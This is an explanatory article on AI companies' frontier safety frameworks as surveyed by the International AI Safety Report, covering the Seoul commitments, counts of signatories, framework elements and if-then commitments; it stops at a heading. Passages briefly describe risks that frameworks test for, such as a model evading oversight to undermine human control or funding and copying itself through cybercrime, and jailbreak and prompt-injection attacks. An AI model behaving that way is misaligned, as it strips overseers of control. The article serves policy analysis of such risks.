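# Company frontier safety frameworks as surveyed by the International AI Safety Report

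## What are the International AI Safety Report and a frontier AI safety framework?

The *International AI Safety Report* is a recurring survey of the scientific evidence on what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. The governments that met at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 mandated it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs it.

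A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will test, monitor and control its most capable models. Companies write these documents themselves, mostly voluntarily. Among other subjects, the International AI Safety Report tries to establish how many companies have a framework, what the frameworks contain and whether they make any difference.

### Who writes the report, and under what rules

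Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). A team of independent researchers drafts the text and, together with the chair, has full discretion over its content. Governments nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which gives only technical feedback on the drafts. That limit matters because several nominees are officials, including France's national coordinator for AI and the chief scientific adviser of the United Kingdom's technology ministry. The British government also started the process and supplies part of the secretariat. In his foreword, Bengio thanks it for agreeing that the scientists should have complete independence.

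Thirty countries nominated members to the panel for the 2025 edition, along with the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries and the same three bodies. The United States, where most of the companies with frameworks have their headquarters, nominated a Department of Commerce official in 2025 but is not on the 2026 list.

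Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) thank industry reviewers including Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. These are eight of the twelve companies that the writers credit with a framework, so most of the companies had a chance to comment on how they were described. The writers adopt such comments only where they think it appropriate. In the reference list of the November 2025 update, they put an asterisk against any work published by an AI company and any preprint where at least half the authors work for one.

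The International AI Safety Report recommends no policies. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that governments, their intended readers, face an "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave the public exposed. They respond by setting out the evidence and its gaps and leaving the choice to governments. For example, they point out that companies have kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, but do not say whether governments should make frameworks compulsory.

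### The editions

The series grew to five publications between May 2024 and February 2026. The exact dates below come from two PR Newswire announcements, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) and *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

| Publication | Date | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
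| The 2025 Report | January 2025 | First full edition, ahead of the Paris summit |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | New capabilities and what they imply for risks |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| The 2026 Report | 3 February 2026 | Second full edition, ahead of the summit in India |

The Key Updates are short supplements that keep the Report current between yearly editions. Writing for the 2025 Report ended on 5 December 2024. Before its publication in January, OpenAI shared early results from a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. In a chair's note added to the finished report, Bengio wrote that until recently he had thought one of those results was out of reach. By October, Bengio (2025) had concluded in *International AI Safety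 Report 2025: First Key Update* that a single yearly publication could not keep pace with a field where significant changes can take months and sometimes weeks.

Many companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by February 2025, about two months after work ended on the 2025 Report, the first full edition. More than half of the frameworks that the Second Key Update covers date from 2025, so the 2025 Report could not have described them.

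The 2026 Report has a narrower scope than its predecessor. It covers only "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability, and drops topics such as bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. It mentions the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as one of the bodies with a broader scope. Bengio also co-chairs that panel, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, but the panel is a separate body with its own reports.

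### General-purpose AI, frontier developers and frameworks

General-purpose AI means models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts, such as writing text or computer code and producing images or audio. A program that only plays chess does not qualify. A frontier developer is a company that builds general-purpose models at or near the current limit of capability. That limit moves whenever someone releases a stronger model, so a model that was at the frontier in 2024 may be far behind it two years later.

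The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier AI safety frameworks as policies that describe how companies plan to test, monitor and control their most capable general-purpose models before deployment. Typically, a company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and states what protections it will add if tests show that a model has it. The company is supposed to decide this before it has a finished model and a launch date. The developers' own rationale for deciding in advance comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that without predefined thresholds, decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc, and the trade-offs between benefit and risk harder to weigh.

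A frontier AI safety framework is a company's own account of what it intends to do. Governments and international organisations also use the word "framework" for documents that set out what they expect of companies, such as China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and the G7 and OECD's Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework.

Companies use different names for their frontier AI safety frameworks. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of frontier models, lists twelve such documents, each with a different title, including Magic's AGI Readiness Policy and xAI's Risk Management Framework. METR calls them "frontier AI safety policies", and Bengio and colleagues note two other names, "Frontier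 AI Frameworks" and "Safety and Security Frameworks".

### From a few companies' practice to the Seoul commitments

METR traces the idea of a frontier safety framework to its own work in 2023 and says Anthropic was the first company to pilot one, in September of that year, with its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework by the end of that year. METR's first comparison of such policies, in August 2024, covered three. Its comparisons are among the most detailed available, but METR helped invent the kind of policy it compares.

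On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists nine American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI) and seven from elsewhere: Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China.

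Four more companies joined the commitments later. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records an addition to the list on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the new companies as Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI.

The signatories' central promise was to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, has a copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sets out what a company should cover in eight numbered undertakings.

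Each company undertook to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It would explain how it chose these thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models were to the thresholds. It would also take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". Companies could define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed it.

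The signatories committed to further develop and deploy a model only if they assessed that the residual risk, the risk left after mitigations, would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below that level.

This promise appears strong because it covers development as well as release, but how much it requires in practice depends on choices left to the company. The company sets the threshold and judges whether the residual risk stays below it, and no outside body has to agree. The company may also change its approach as the science develops, provided that it explains the change publicly.

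The transparency commitments also leave companies some discretion. Signatories promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. In those cases, they should still share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models' risks and their adherence to their frameworks. Under a literal reading, a company that involves no outsiders could keep this last promise by saying so.

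At the same summit, 27 nations agreed in a ministerial statement to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to a separate UK government release. The statement placed no duty on any company.

Bengio welcomed the companies' commitments at the time, especially the promise to halt models that present extreme risks. He added in a press release that a voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". He was speaking in his own name, and the report he chairs does not give such advice. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who later helped write the 2025 Report, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety.

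### Existence, adherence and effectiveness

Whether frameworks let the public make that judgement depends on whether a company has one, whether the company follows it, and whether following it reduces harm. These three things are easy to confuse.

Whether a company has a framework can be checked by looking at what it has published, though some cases are debatable. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, showed seven signatories without a framework in March 2025, a month after the Paris deadline. Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and Nvidia were among them, though Nvidia published one later. METR did not count IBM's summary of its existing governance practices as a framework, but it did list xAI's draft.

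Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 Report that "industry commitments to safety governance have expanded", which they count among the year's key developments. They support this with the number of companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. This evidence fits the claim, because a published framework is a commitment. It doesn't show that companies have become more careful, although a hurried reader could take the sentence to mean that.

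Adherence is harder to observe, because most of what a framework promises takes place inside the company. An outsider who has only the framework cannot tell which tests the staff ran, how hard they tried to draw out a model's full abilities, or whether a launch waited until a safeguard was ready. The Second Key Update, by Bengio and colleagues, cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarks for AI-generated content and worst on the security of model weights, the learned parameters a thief would need to run a stolen model. Most frameworks also contain promises about weight security, so the finding is a reason for some doubt. But the study covered other promises, so it does not show whether a given company has kept to its framework.

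A company's adherence to its framework does not show whether the framework is effective. A company might follow its framework to the letter and prevent no harm, because it set its thresholds so high that no dangerous model ever reaches them, or because the safeguards it adds do not stop a determined attacker. Another company might skip a test it had promised to run and cause no harm, because the model was not dangerous. Measuring effectiveness requires knowing how much harm there would have been without the framework, which a compliance record does not show. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the overall effectiveness of frameworks and of newer technical safeguards remains uncertain, and they attribute this to a shortage of shared metrics and evaluation methods for judging how safeguards perform in the real world over time.

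## How many companies have published frameworks, according to the report?

By November 2025, at least twelve companies had a frontier AI safety framework, more than twice as many as at the start of that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Ten months earlier, the 2025 Report's overview of risk management gave no number. It described what a few companies were doing, explained why these practices might help governments, and warned that the tests they relied on were not good enough.

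### Company frameworks in the 2025 Report

The 2025 Report has a table of 26 practices for managing risk. Company frameworks appear there as "if-then commitments", which are promises to take a stated action if a model reaches a stated level of capability. Bengio and colleagues write that some developers use such commitments "as responsible scaling policies or similar frameworks". They cite three documents: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2023, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2024 and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

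In the text around the table, the International AI Safety Report calls voluntary capability thresholds "an increasingly common practice" among developers, but it cites only OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. Two companies are thin evidence of a trend, though the practice did soon become more common.

Their example is Anthropic's policy, in which the company committed to put several layers of defence against misuse in place as soon as it found that a model could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

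Bengio and colleagues see an advantage in such thresholds because people can observe and, to some extent, measure a model's capabilities. They add that capability is only one of several indicators of risk, and that a capability test is not a full risk assessment. How much harm a model does also depends on who uses it and where.

The International AI Safety Report says that most of the practices it describes were not yet validated, standardised or widely used. Companies' efforts varied, and developers often decided for themselves how much risk to tolerate.

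Bengio and colleagues also give an economic reason why a company might hesitate to make strict promises. Training a leading model is expensive (an estimated $40 million for GPT-4), while answering one more question costs a few cents. The leading company can therefore serve a large market cheaply, and skimping on testing may help a company get ahead. The researchers conclude that developers may find it hard to commit to strict standards on their own. They concede that nobody has directly studied safety spending in the AI market, and that a company could lose its users' trust by releasing risky models.

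If the argument is right, it may help explain why so many frameworks appeared at about the same time. A company that promises on its own to stop at a threshold could fall behind competitors that make no such promise. The Seoul commitments, with their shared deadline of February 2025, reduced that disadvantage for the companies that signed.

### The evidence dilemma

According to the 2025 Report, the main hope for frameworks is that they could ease the "evidence dilemma", governments' choice between acting too early on weak evidence and waiting too long for strong evidence.

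The dilemma is worst when a risk grows suddenly. The International AI Safety Report gives the example of students cheating with general-purpose AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. Schools that waited for good data would have had very little time to prepare. Preparing too late for a risk such as AI help with biological weapons would lead to far greater harm.

One of the key findings of the 2025 Report is that "early warning systems and risk management frameworks" may reduce the dilemma. This finding concerns governments as well as companies. The Report distinguishes between arrangements that trigger specific measures when new evidence of a risk appears and arrangements that require a developer to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model.

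A commitment that takes effect only under a set condition lets people agree on a measure before they have to carry it out. For example, a company can decide today to restrict access to any model that gives real help to a novice weapon-maker. The restriction burdens the company very little if no such model appears, and if one does, nobody has to start debating the response from scratch.

If a company has to make the case that a model is safe before releasing it, it can no longer release the model just because nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

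OpenAI's tests for biological risk show how a company could see its models approaching a risk threshold before they reach it. The 2025 Report mentions a major company that had raised its assessment of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". METR reports that OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini as medium risk because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. OpenAI later found that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help to novices. Under the second version of OpenAI's framework, a model that can give novices such help is at the "High" level, which requires safeguards before release.

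According to Bengio and colleagues, by late 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all applied stronger safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons. None of the companies had shown that its model was dangerous, and acting under that uncertainty is one answer to the dilemma. The evidence comes from the companies' own reports, and Bengio and colleagues call the safeguards precautionary but do not say that the frameworks caused them.

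A framework does not remove the dilemma altogether, because someone still has to decide where the threshold lies and how much evidence is enough to show that a model has crossed it. A company may set the threshold too low and adopt protections it did not need, or set it too high and act too late. Governments risk the same two errors, but the company makes its choice in advance and in writing.

### Why the tests might not support the promises

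A promise to act when a model can do something dangerous depends on a test that can detect that ability. In the 2025 Report, Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap," meaning that safety tests at the time were not thorough enough to meet the commitments companies and governments had already made, and a model could pass all of them and still be unsafe.

Their example is o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Users found ways around its safety training within days, and researchers publicised a reliable method three weeks after the release. This shows that testing before release can miss serious weaknesses. But the weakness was in the model's refusals, and most capability thresholds concern what a model can do when it does not refuse, so the example is weaker evidence that companies would overlook a dangerous capability.

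Other problems that Bengio and colleagues describe bear on capability more directly:

- Small changes in the wording of a question can have a large effect on how well a model does on a standard test.
- A model may have seen the test questions during training, which makes its score meaningless.
- To measure a dangerous ability, testers need a version of the model that has not learned to refuse, and companies only sometimes provide one.
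- Some companies gave outside testers only several days with a new model.

A search that finds no dangerous behaviour proves little, because the searchers may have missed it. A more direct method is to test whether people with the model's help do better at a harmful task than people without it. Bengio and colleagues call such tests "human uplift studies" and note that it is hard to make the conditions resemble ordinary use and to choose what to measure.

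According to the International AI Safety Report, many leading developers had agreed to match their safeguards to the assessed risk of their systems, but nobody had a fully validated, systematic way to assess how likely or severe the harms were. The report concludes that putting the commitments into practice would take "a substantially more mature field of risk assessment".

The warning dates from January 2025, before most of the twelve companies had a framework. It gives another reason why adherence may not prevent harm. A company without a reliable test could follow its framework in good faith and still release a model that had crossed the threshold.

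### The twelve companies

Bengio and colleagues name the twelve companies in a footnote to the Second Key Update. METR lists the same twelve in the December 2025 version of its comparison, with the titles shown here.

| Company | Framework as of December 2025 | First published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, v2.2 | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, Version 2 | 2023 |
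| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, Version 3.0 | 2024 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Probably 2024 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Probably 2024 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Probably 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Probably 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Probably 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Probably 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Probably 2025 |
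| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Probably 2025 |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | 2025, after March |

The dates marked "probably" are inferences from the growth that Bengio and colleagues report. They write that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025 and that over half of the twelve announced theirs that year. Either figure implies that at least seven of the twelve frameworks date from 2025 and at most five from earlier.

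The best fit for "more than doubled" is that five companies had published frameworks before 2025 and seven more did so during the year, for a total of twelve. At least three had frameworks by the end of 2024, because the 2025 Report cites them. A starting number of three or four is possible, but the total would then have quadrupled or tripled, and a writer who knew that would be unlikely to choose "more than doubled".

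The order of METR's list suggests which five companies these are. The list starts with Anthropic, which was the first company to have a framework, and ends with Nvidia, which still had none in March 2025. If METR added the names in between roughly as the frameworks appeared, the fourth and fifth companies are Magic and Naver.

### Where the count comes from

The count is almost certainly based on METR's list. The footnote in the Second Key Update lists METR's twelve companies in METR's order, which is neither alphabetical nor by size, and two groups are unlikely to have chosen that order separately. The International AI Safety Report therefore does not independently confirm METR's number, and if METR overlooked a company, the report probably omits it too.

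This matters less than it would for a claim about what happens inside companies, because anyone can find and read the twelve documents. But reading them doesn't settle which ones should count as frontier safety frameworks. METR applies the term generously. It includes Nvidia and Cohere, for example, though it notes that both emphasise risks in particular domains and do not focus solely on catastrophe.

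Under a stricter definition, nine companies had a framework at the end of 2025. The 2025 Report described frameworks as if-then commitments, which need a threshold. METR finds capability thresholds in all twelve frameworks except those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia.

The number of companies with frameworks probably also more than doubled in 2025 under the stricter definition. Of the nine companies with thresholds, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic probably had a framework before 2025, which would mean a rise from four to nine. However, METR examined the December 2025 texts, and an earlier version of a framework may have lacked something that a later one has.

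### Published, announced or updated

The International AI Safety Report describes the twelve companies in several ways that differ in meaning. The Second Key Update alone says that the companies "have" frameworks, "reportedly have" them, have "adopted" them, have "published or announced" them and have "published" them. The 2026 Report refers to companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. A summary by the Australian government says that twelve companies published frameworks in 2025.

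| Wording | Where it appears | Which companies it covers |
|---|---|---|
| "have" or "reportedly have" | Second Key Update | Any company with a framework, whatever its date |
| "published or announced" | Second Key Update | Also a company that has announced a framework without releasing the text |
| "published" | Second Key Update, footnote | Only companies whose framework is public |
| Published or updated in 2025 | 2026 Report | Companies with a new framework or a new version in that year |
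| Published in 2025 | Australian government summary | On a natural reading, only companies with a new framework in that year |

METR and the Second Key Update both report that all twelve companies have published their frameworks, so the number is the same whether one counts published or announced frameworks. The distinction could have mattered because the signatories in Seoul promised to publish, and a company that announces a framework but withholds the text has not kept that promise.

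The 2026 Report's statement that twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025 is harder to confirm, because it requires every company on METR's list to have done so that year. Seven probably published for the first time. Three more updated theirs, with OpenAI going from the trial version cited in the 2025 Report to Version 2, Google DeepMind going from version 1.0 to 3.0, and Anthropic replacing its October 2024 text with version 2.2. The other two, Magic and Naver, would each have to have revised an older framework. The statement may well be true, but METR's list doesn't confirm it because it shows no version number for either company.

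The Australian summary is wrong if it means that all twelve frameworks were new, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. Someone probably shortened "published or updated" to "published", which would lead a reader to conclude that all twelve companies first published their frameworks in 2025.

Nearly all of the growth in 2025 came in a burst around the Seoul deadline in February, so the phrase "more than doubled in 2025" can also wrongly suggest that companies joined steadily throughout the year. By March, METR's list already had only seven signatories without a framework, and only Nvidia among them seems to have joined the list between then and December. Bengio and colleagues write in one place that the number has more than doubled "since early 2025", which is true if they are counting from January but not from March.

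The burst of publications suggests that the Seoul commitments had some effect, since the companies had promised a document by a certain date and many produced one at about that time. It also suggests that the deadline accounted for most of that effect, because most of the companies that missed it went on without a framework.

### Signatories without a framework

All twelve companies on METR's list signed the Seoul commitments, either at the summit or later. Twenty companies signed in total, so 60% of them had published a framework by December 2025. A comparison of the two lists leaves eight that had not:

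- IBM and Inflection AI, from the United States
- Samsung Electronics, from South Korea
- the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates
- Mistral AI, from France
- Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, from China

This is more than METR's March figure would suggest, since seven minus Nvidia is six. The difference is probably because some signatories had published a document that METR lists separately and does not count as a framework, such as IBM's summary of its existing governance practices. Whether eight signatories broke their promise or only six depends on how much a document must contain to count as "a safety framework focused on severe risks".

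American companies kept the promise far more often than others. METR's list includes nine of the eleven American signatories and three of the nine from other countries (Naver, G42 and Cohere). None of the three Chinese signatories is on it.

The gap at Mistral AI matters more than some others because the company releases models with open weights, which anyone can download and change. The 2025 Report points out that once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw all the copies. A company that sells access through its own website can add a safeguard after release, but a company that publishes weights has to make its most important safety decision, the one a framework is meant to govern, before release.

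The twenty signatories also do not represent the companies at the frontier well. Bengio and colleagues included Hunyuan-Large, from the Chinese company Tencent, among their examples of the most powerful language models at the end of 2024. In his note on developments after the report was written, Bengio singled out R1, from DeepSeek, also a Chinese company. Neither company signed the Seoul commitments or appears on METR's list, and some signatories have never had a model among the world's strongest. The 60% figure measures how many signatories kept their promise and is a poor guide to the share of the most capable models that a framework covers.

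### Pledges by Chinese companies

METR's list includes no Chinese companies, but seventeen have made their own safety pledges, separately from the Seoul commitments.

A shared pledge differs from a framework because it need not say what any one company will do about a particular model. The Seoul commitments were also a shared pledge, and eight of the companies that signed them, including IBM and Mistral AI, have no framework on METR's list. It would be inconsistent to credit the seventeen Chinese companies with frameworks for signing a pledge without also crediting these eight.

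Chinese developers may do safety planning that the list doesn't capture, because METR counts only public documents of a certain type. A company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing would not be on the list. The list would also include a company that published a framework and ignored it. Bengio and colleagues allow for some omissions by writing "at least" twelve in most places, though they write only "12" in one summary.

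### The count after 2025

When METR updated its comparison in December 2025, some of the companies had revised their frameworks, but the number of companies was still twelve. That figure describes the end of 2025 and may not hold for late 2026.

Later counts will also mean something different, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write a framework, comply with it and publish it on their websites. Up to 2025, a company added to the list had usually chosen to publish or kept a voluntary promise, but where a law requires publication, a new addition may show only that the law applies to that company.

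## What do the frameworks have in common?

Bengio and colleagues list four elements that frameworks "commonly include": model evaluations, capability thresholds, security measures for model weights, and mitigations. Not every framework has all four. METR divided the same material into nine elements and found only three of them in all twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
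|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
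| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Updating the framework | 12 | None |

Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) have all nine elements in their frameworks, and Cohere has four. But METR gives credit generously. It counts Nvidia among the companies with conditions for halting development because Nvidia refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", although the passage METR quotes gives no conditions. It credits xAI with conditions for halting deployment because xAI set a maximum rate at which a released model may answer restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The table shows which subjects a company addresses, but little about how much the company has promised.

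### The four elements in the Second Key Update

Companies run model evaluations to find a model's dangerous abilities before anybody else does. The hard part is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Refusals can hide what a model can do until someone finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that avoids the refusals. Anthropic therefore committed to testing versions of its models without the safety training, and to allowing for the tools, extra training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. OpenAI made a similar promise, and added that it regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may turn out to do.

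The timing of tests matters too. A company that tests only just before release ignores the risk that someone could steal a dangerous model from its servers in the preceding months. A model can also become more capable after release as people build better tools around it, so Microsoft committed to repeating its first round of checks at least every six months.

A capability threshold specifies in advance which test results call for action. Amazon's threshold for CBRN weapons, for example, is the ability to give expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. The help must go beyond what public research and existing tools offer, since a model that repeats a textbook adds little to the danger. Without thresholds, no test result would oblige a company's management to act, so nobody could complain that it had ignored an alarming one.

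Security measures protect a model's weights from theft. METR notes that deployment mitigations work only while the developer has secure possession of the weights. Anyone else who obtains them can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests and run it without the company's filters. Companies encrypt the weights, limit which employees can access them, and hire specialists to try to steal them. Several grade their security by the kind of attacker it should withstand, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. Google DeepMind recommends level 2 on that scale for a model that could help with CBRN weapons. It recommends level 4 for one that could do the work of its own AI research teams, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt that level together.

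Mitigations are what a company does about a danger it has found. They include training a model to refuse, blocking harmful answers, checking who the users are, restricting access and, in the extreme case, stopping development. Companies combine them because each one fails some of the time. Bengio and colleagues report that in tests of prompt injection, which uses specially designed inputs to get past a model's safeguards, attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time. Several layers are more likely to stop an attack than one, though a skilled attacker can design an attack to break each layer in turn.

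### Halting, accountability and updating

Bengio and colleagues treat a pause as one kind of mitigation. METR lists halting deployment and halting development separately, and G42's framework illustrates why. G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot achieve the necessary protection against misuse, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot achieve the necessary security. Withholding a model from the market stops the public from misusing it, but a thief can still take it from the company's servers.

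The version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared went further. If even temporary measures could not protect a model adequately, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. Anthropic described this situation as unlikely.

METR uses "accountability" to cover who makes the decisions and who else hears about them. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy to that officer. Naver leaves final decisions to its board or the board's risk management committee, and G42 has a governance board made up of its general counsel and three other senior employees. These arrangements make someone responsible for objecting when a product team wants to skip a test. But they are mostly internal, so that person usually works for the company that wants to launch the product.

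All twelve companies expect to revise their frameworks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon promise a review at least once a year, and Microsoft discusses possible improvements every six months. Without revisions, a company would keep testing only for the risks it thought of at the start. But revisions can also loosen a framework. Magic, which develops coding models, has set a test score above which its main safety commitments take effect. It says it may raise that score, with its board's approval, if public evidence shows that more capable models are safe.

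### The risks that frameworks cover

According to Bengio and colleagues, frameworks focus mainly on CBRN weapons, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour by AI models. METR's list of the risks in each framework supports this, although coverage of autonomy is thinner:

- Eleven of the twelve companies mention biological or chemical weapons. The exception is Cohere, which is concerned with malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination.
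- Eleven mention cyber attacks or malware, all except Naver. Anthropic is a partial case, because in December 2025 it listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate and had not set a threshold for it.
- Eight cover some form of autonomy. METR lists none for Meta, G42 or Cohere, and Nvidia treats a model's autonomy as one of the things that determine its risk category.

Two companies that both cover "autonomous behaviour" can be testing for quite different things. Amazon and OpenAI mean AI that automates AI research, which could improve models faster than people can build safeguards for them. Magic also includes a model that pays for its own computing through cybercrime and uses the proceeds to copy itself. Naver and xAI refer to "loss of control".

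Google DeepMind widened its list of risk domains in 2025. By November, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* listed harmful manipulation as one of four, alongside CBRN, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The company is concerned that a model could be persuasive enough to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Nvidia's framework also covers persuasion and manipulation.

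The other addition is misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind calls its approach to this risk exploratory. The company looks for a model that understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This threshold is unusual because it depends partly on the company's own uncertainty.

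### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky explained the reasoning behind most of these elements in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his version, the company also promises to delay release or development if the required mitigations are not ready. He credits the term "if-then commitments" to another paper. In 2023, he had worked with METR to define such policies and argue for them publicly. He wrote his own example so that no company's commercial or legal interests would make it less clear.

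The commitment starts from a threat model, an account of how the harm would happen. In Karnofsky's example, few people have the expertise to make a chemical or biological weapon, and very few of them want to. An AI model that could replace an expert adviser would make that expertise available to anyone with access to the model, including terrorists.

The company then turns the threat model into a threshold, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire". His tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10%. The figures are only illustrations, but a threshold without figures leaves much to the judgement of whoever applies it.

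The next step is to test the model. The ideal experiment would give a group of such people basic equipment, a search engine and the model, then compare their success rate with that of a group without the model. Nobody can run this experiment, because success would mean releasing a weapon. Researchers can get closer to it by setting laboratory tasks with a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert play a future model, advising people by chat, and then build automatic tests from the questions that came up. Both methods take time and money. The most common tests in 2024 were much simpler sets of questions about chemistry and biology.

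These simple tests are useful because a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be able to replace an expert adviser. They cannot show that a model is dangerous, though, because coaching a beginner through months of laboratory work is far harder than answering the questions.

Karnofsky recommends a safety margin for this reason, and because a model may do better later with improved prompts or tools. The company acts when a model seems close to the tripwire, before it is clearly past it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* provides for such a margin with "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold that flags when a model may be nearing a critical capability level.

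If a company finds that its model is too close to the dangerous capability, the safeguards become compulsory. In Karnofsky's example, the company may release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting the dangerous advice. It must also store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A company that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

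Somebody then has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough by assessing the residual risk. One method is red teaming, in which a dedicated team tries to break the safeguards and approves them only if it fails. Some companies write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already write them. A safety case for an AI model has to connect the test results, the safeguards and who will have access, because none of these alone shows that a release is acceptable.

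Google DeepMind has committed not to release a model that has reached a critical level until an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. It may revise the case after release if monitoring produces new evidence. Bengio and colleagues write that several leading developers now refer to safety cases in their frameworks, but that adoption is limited and experts disagree about whether the method suits general-purpose AI.

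The last step is the decision to release a model, which company executives usually make. OpenAI's leadership decides after hearing from an internal safety group and may accept any residual risk. Microsoft's executives receive a recommendation that includes an argument that the model's benefits outweigh its residual risk.

Karnofsky expects if-then commitments to appeal even to people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive. He concedes that the commitments work only for a small number of sudden catastrophes that a company can prevent, and work badly for harm that builds up through many small incidents. This probably partly explains why most frameworks concentrate on weapons and cyber attacks.

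### The safeguards of 2025

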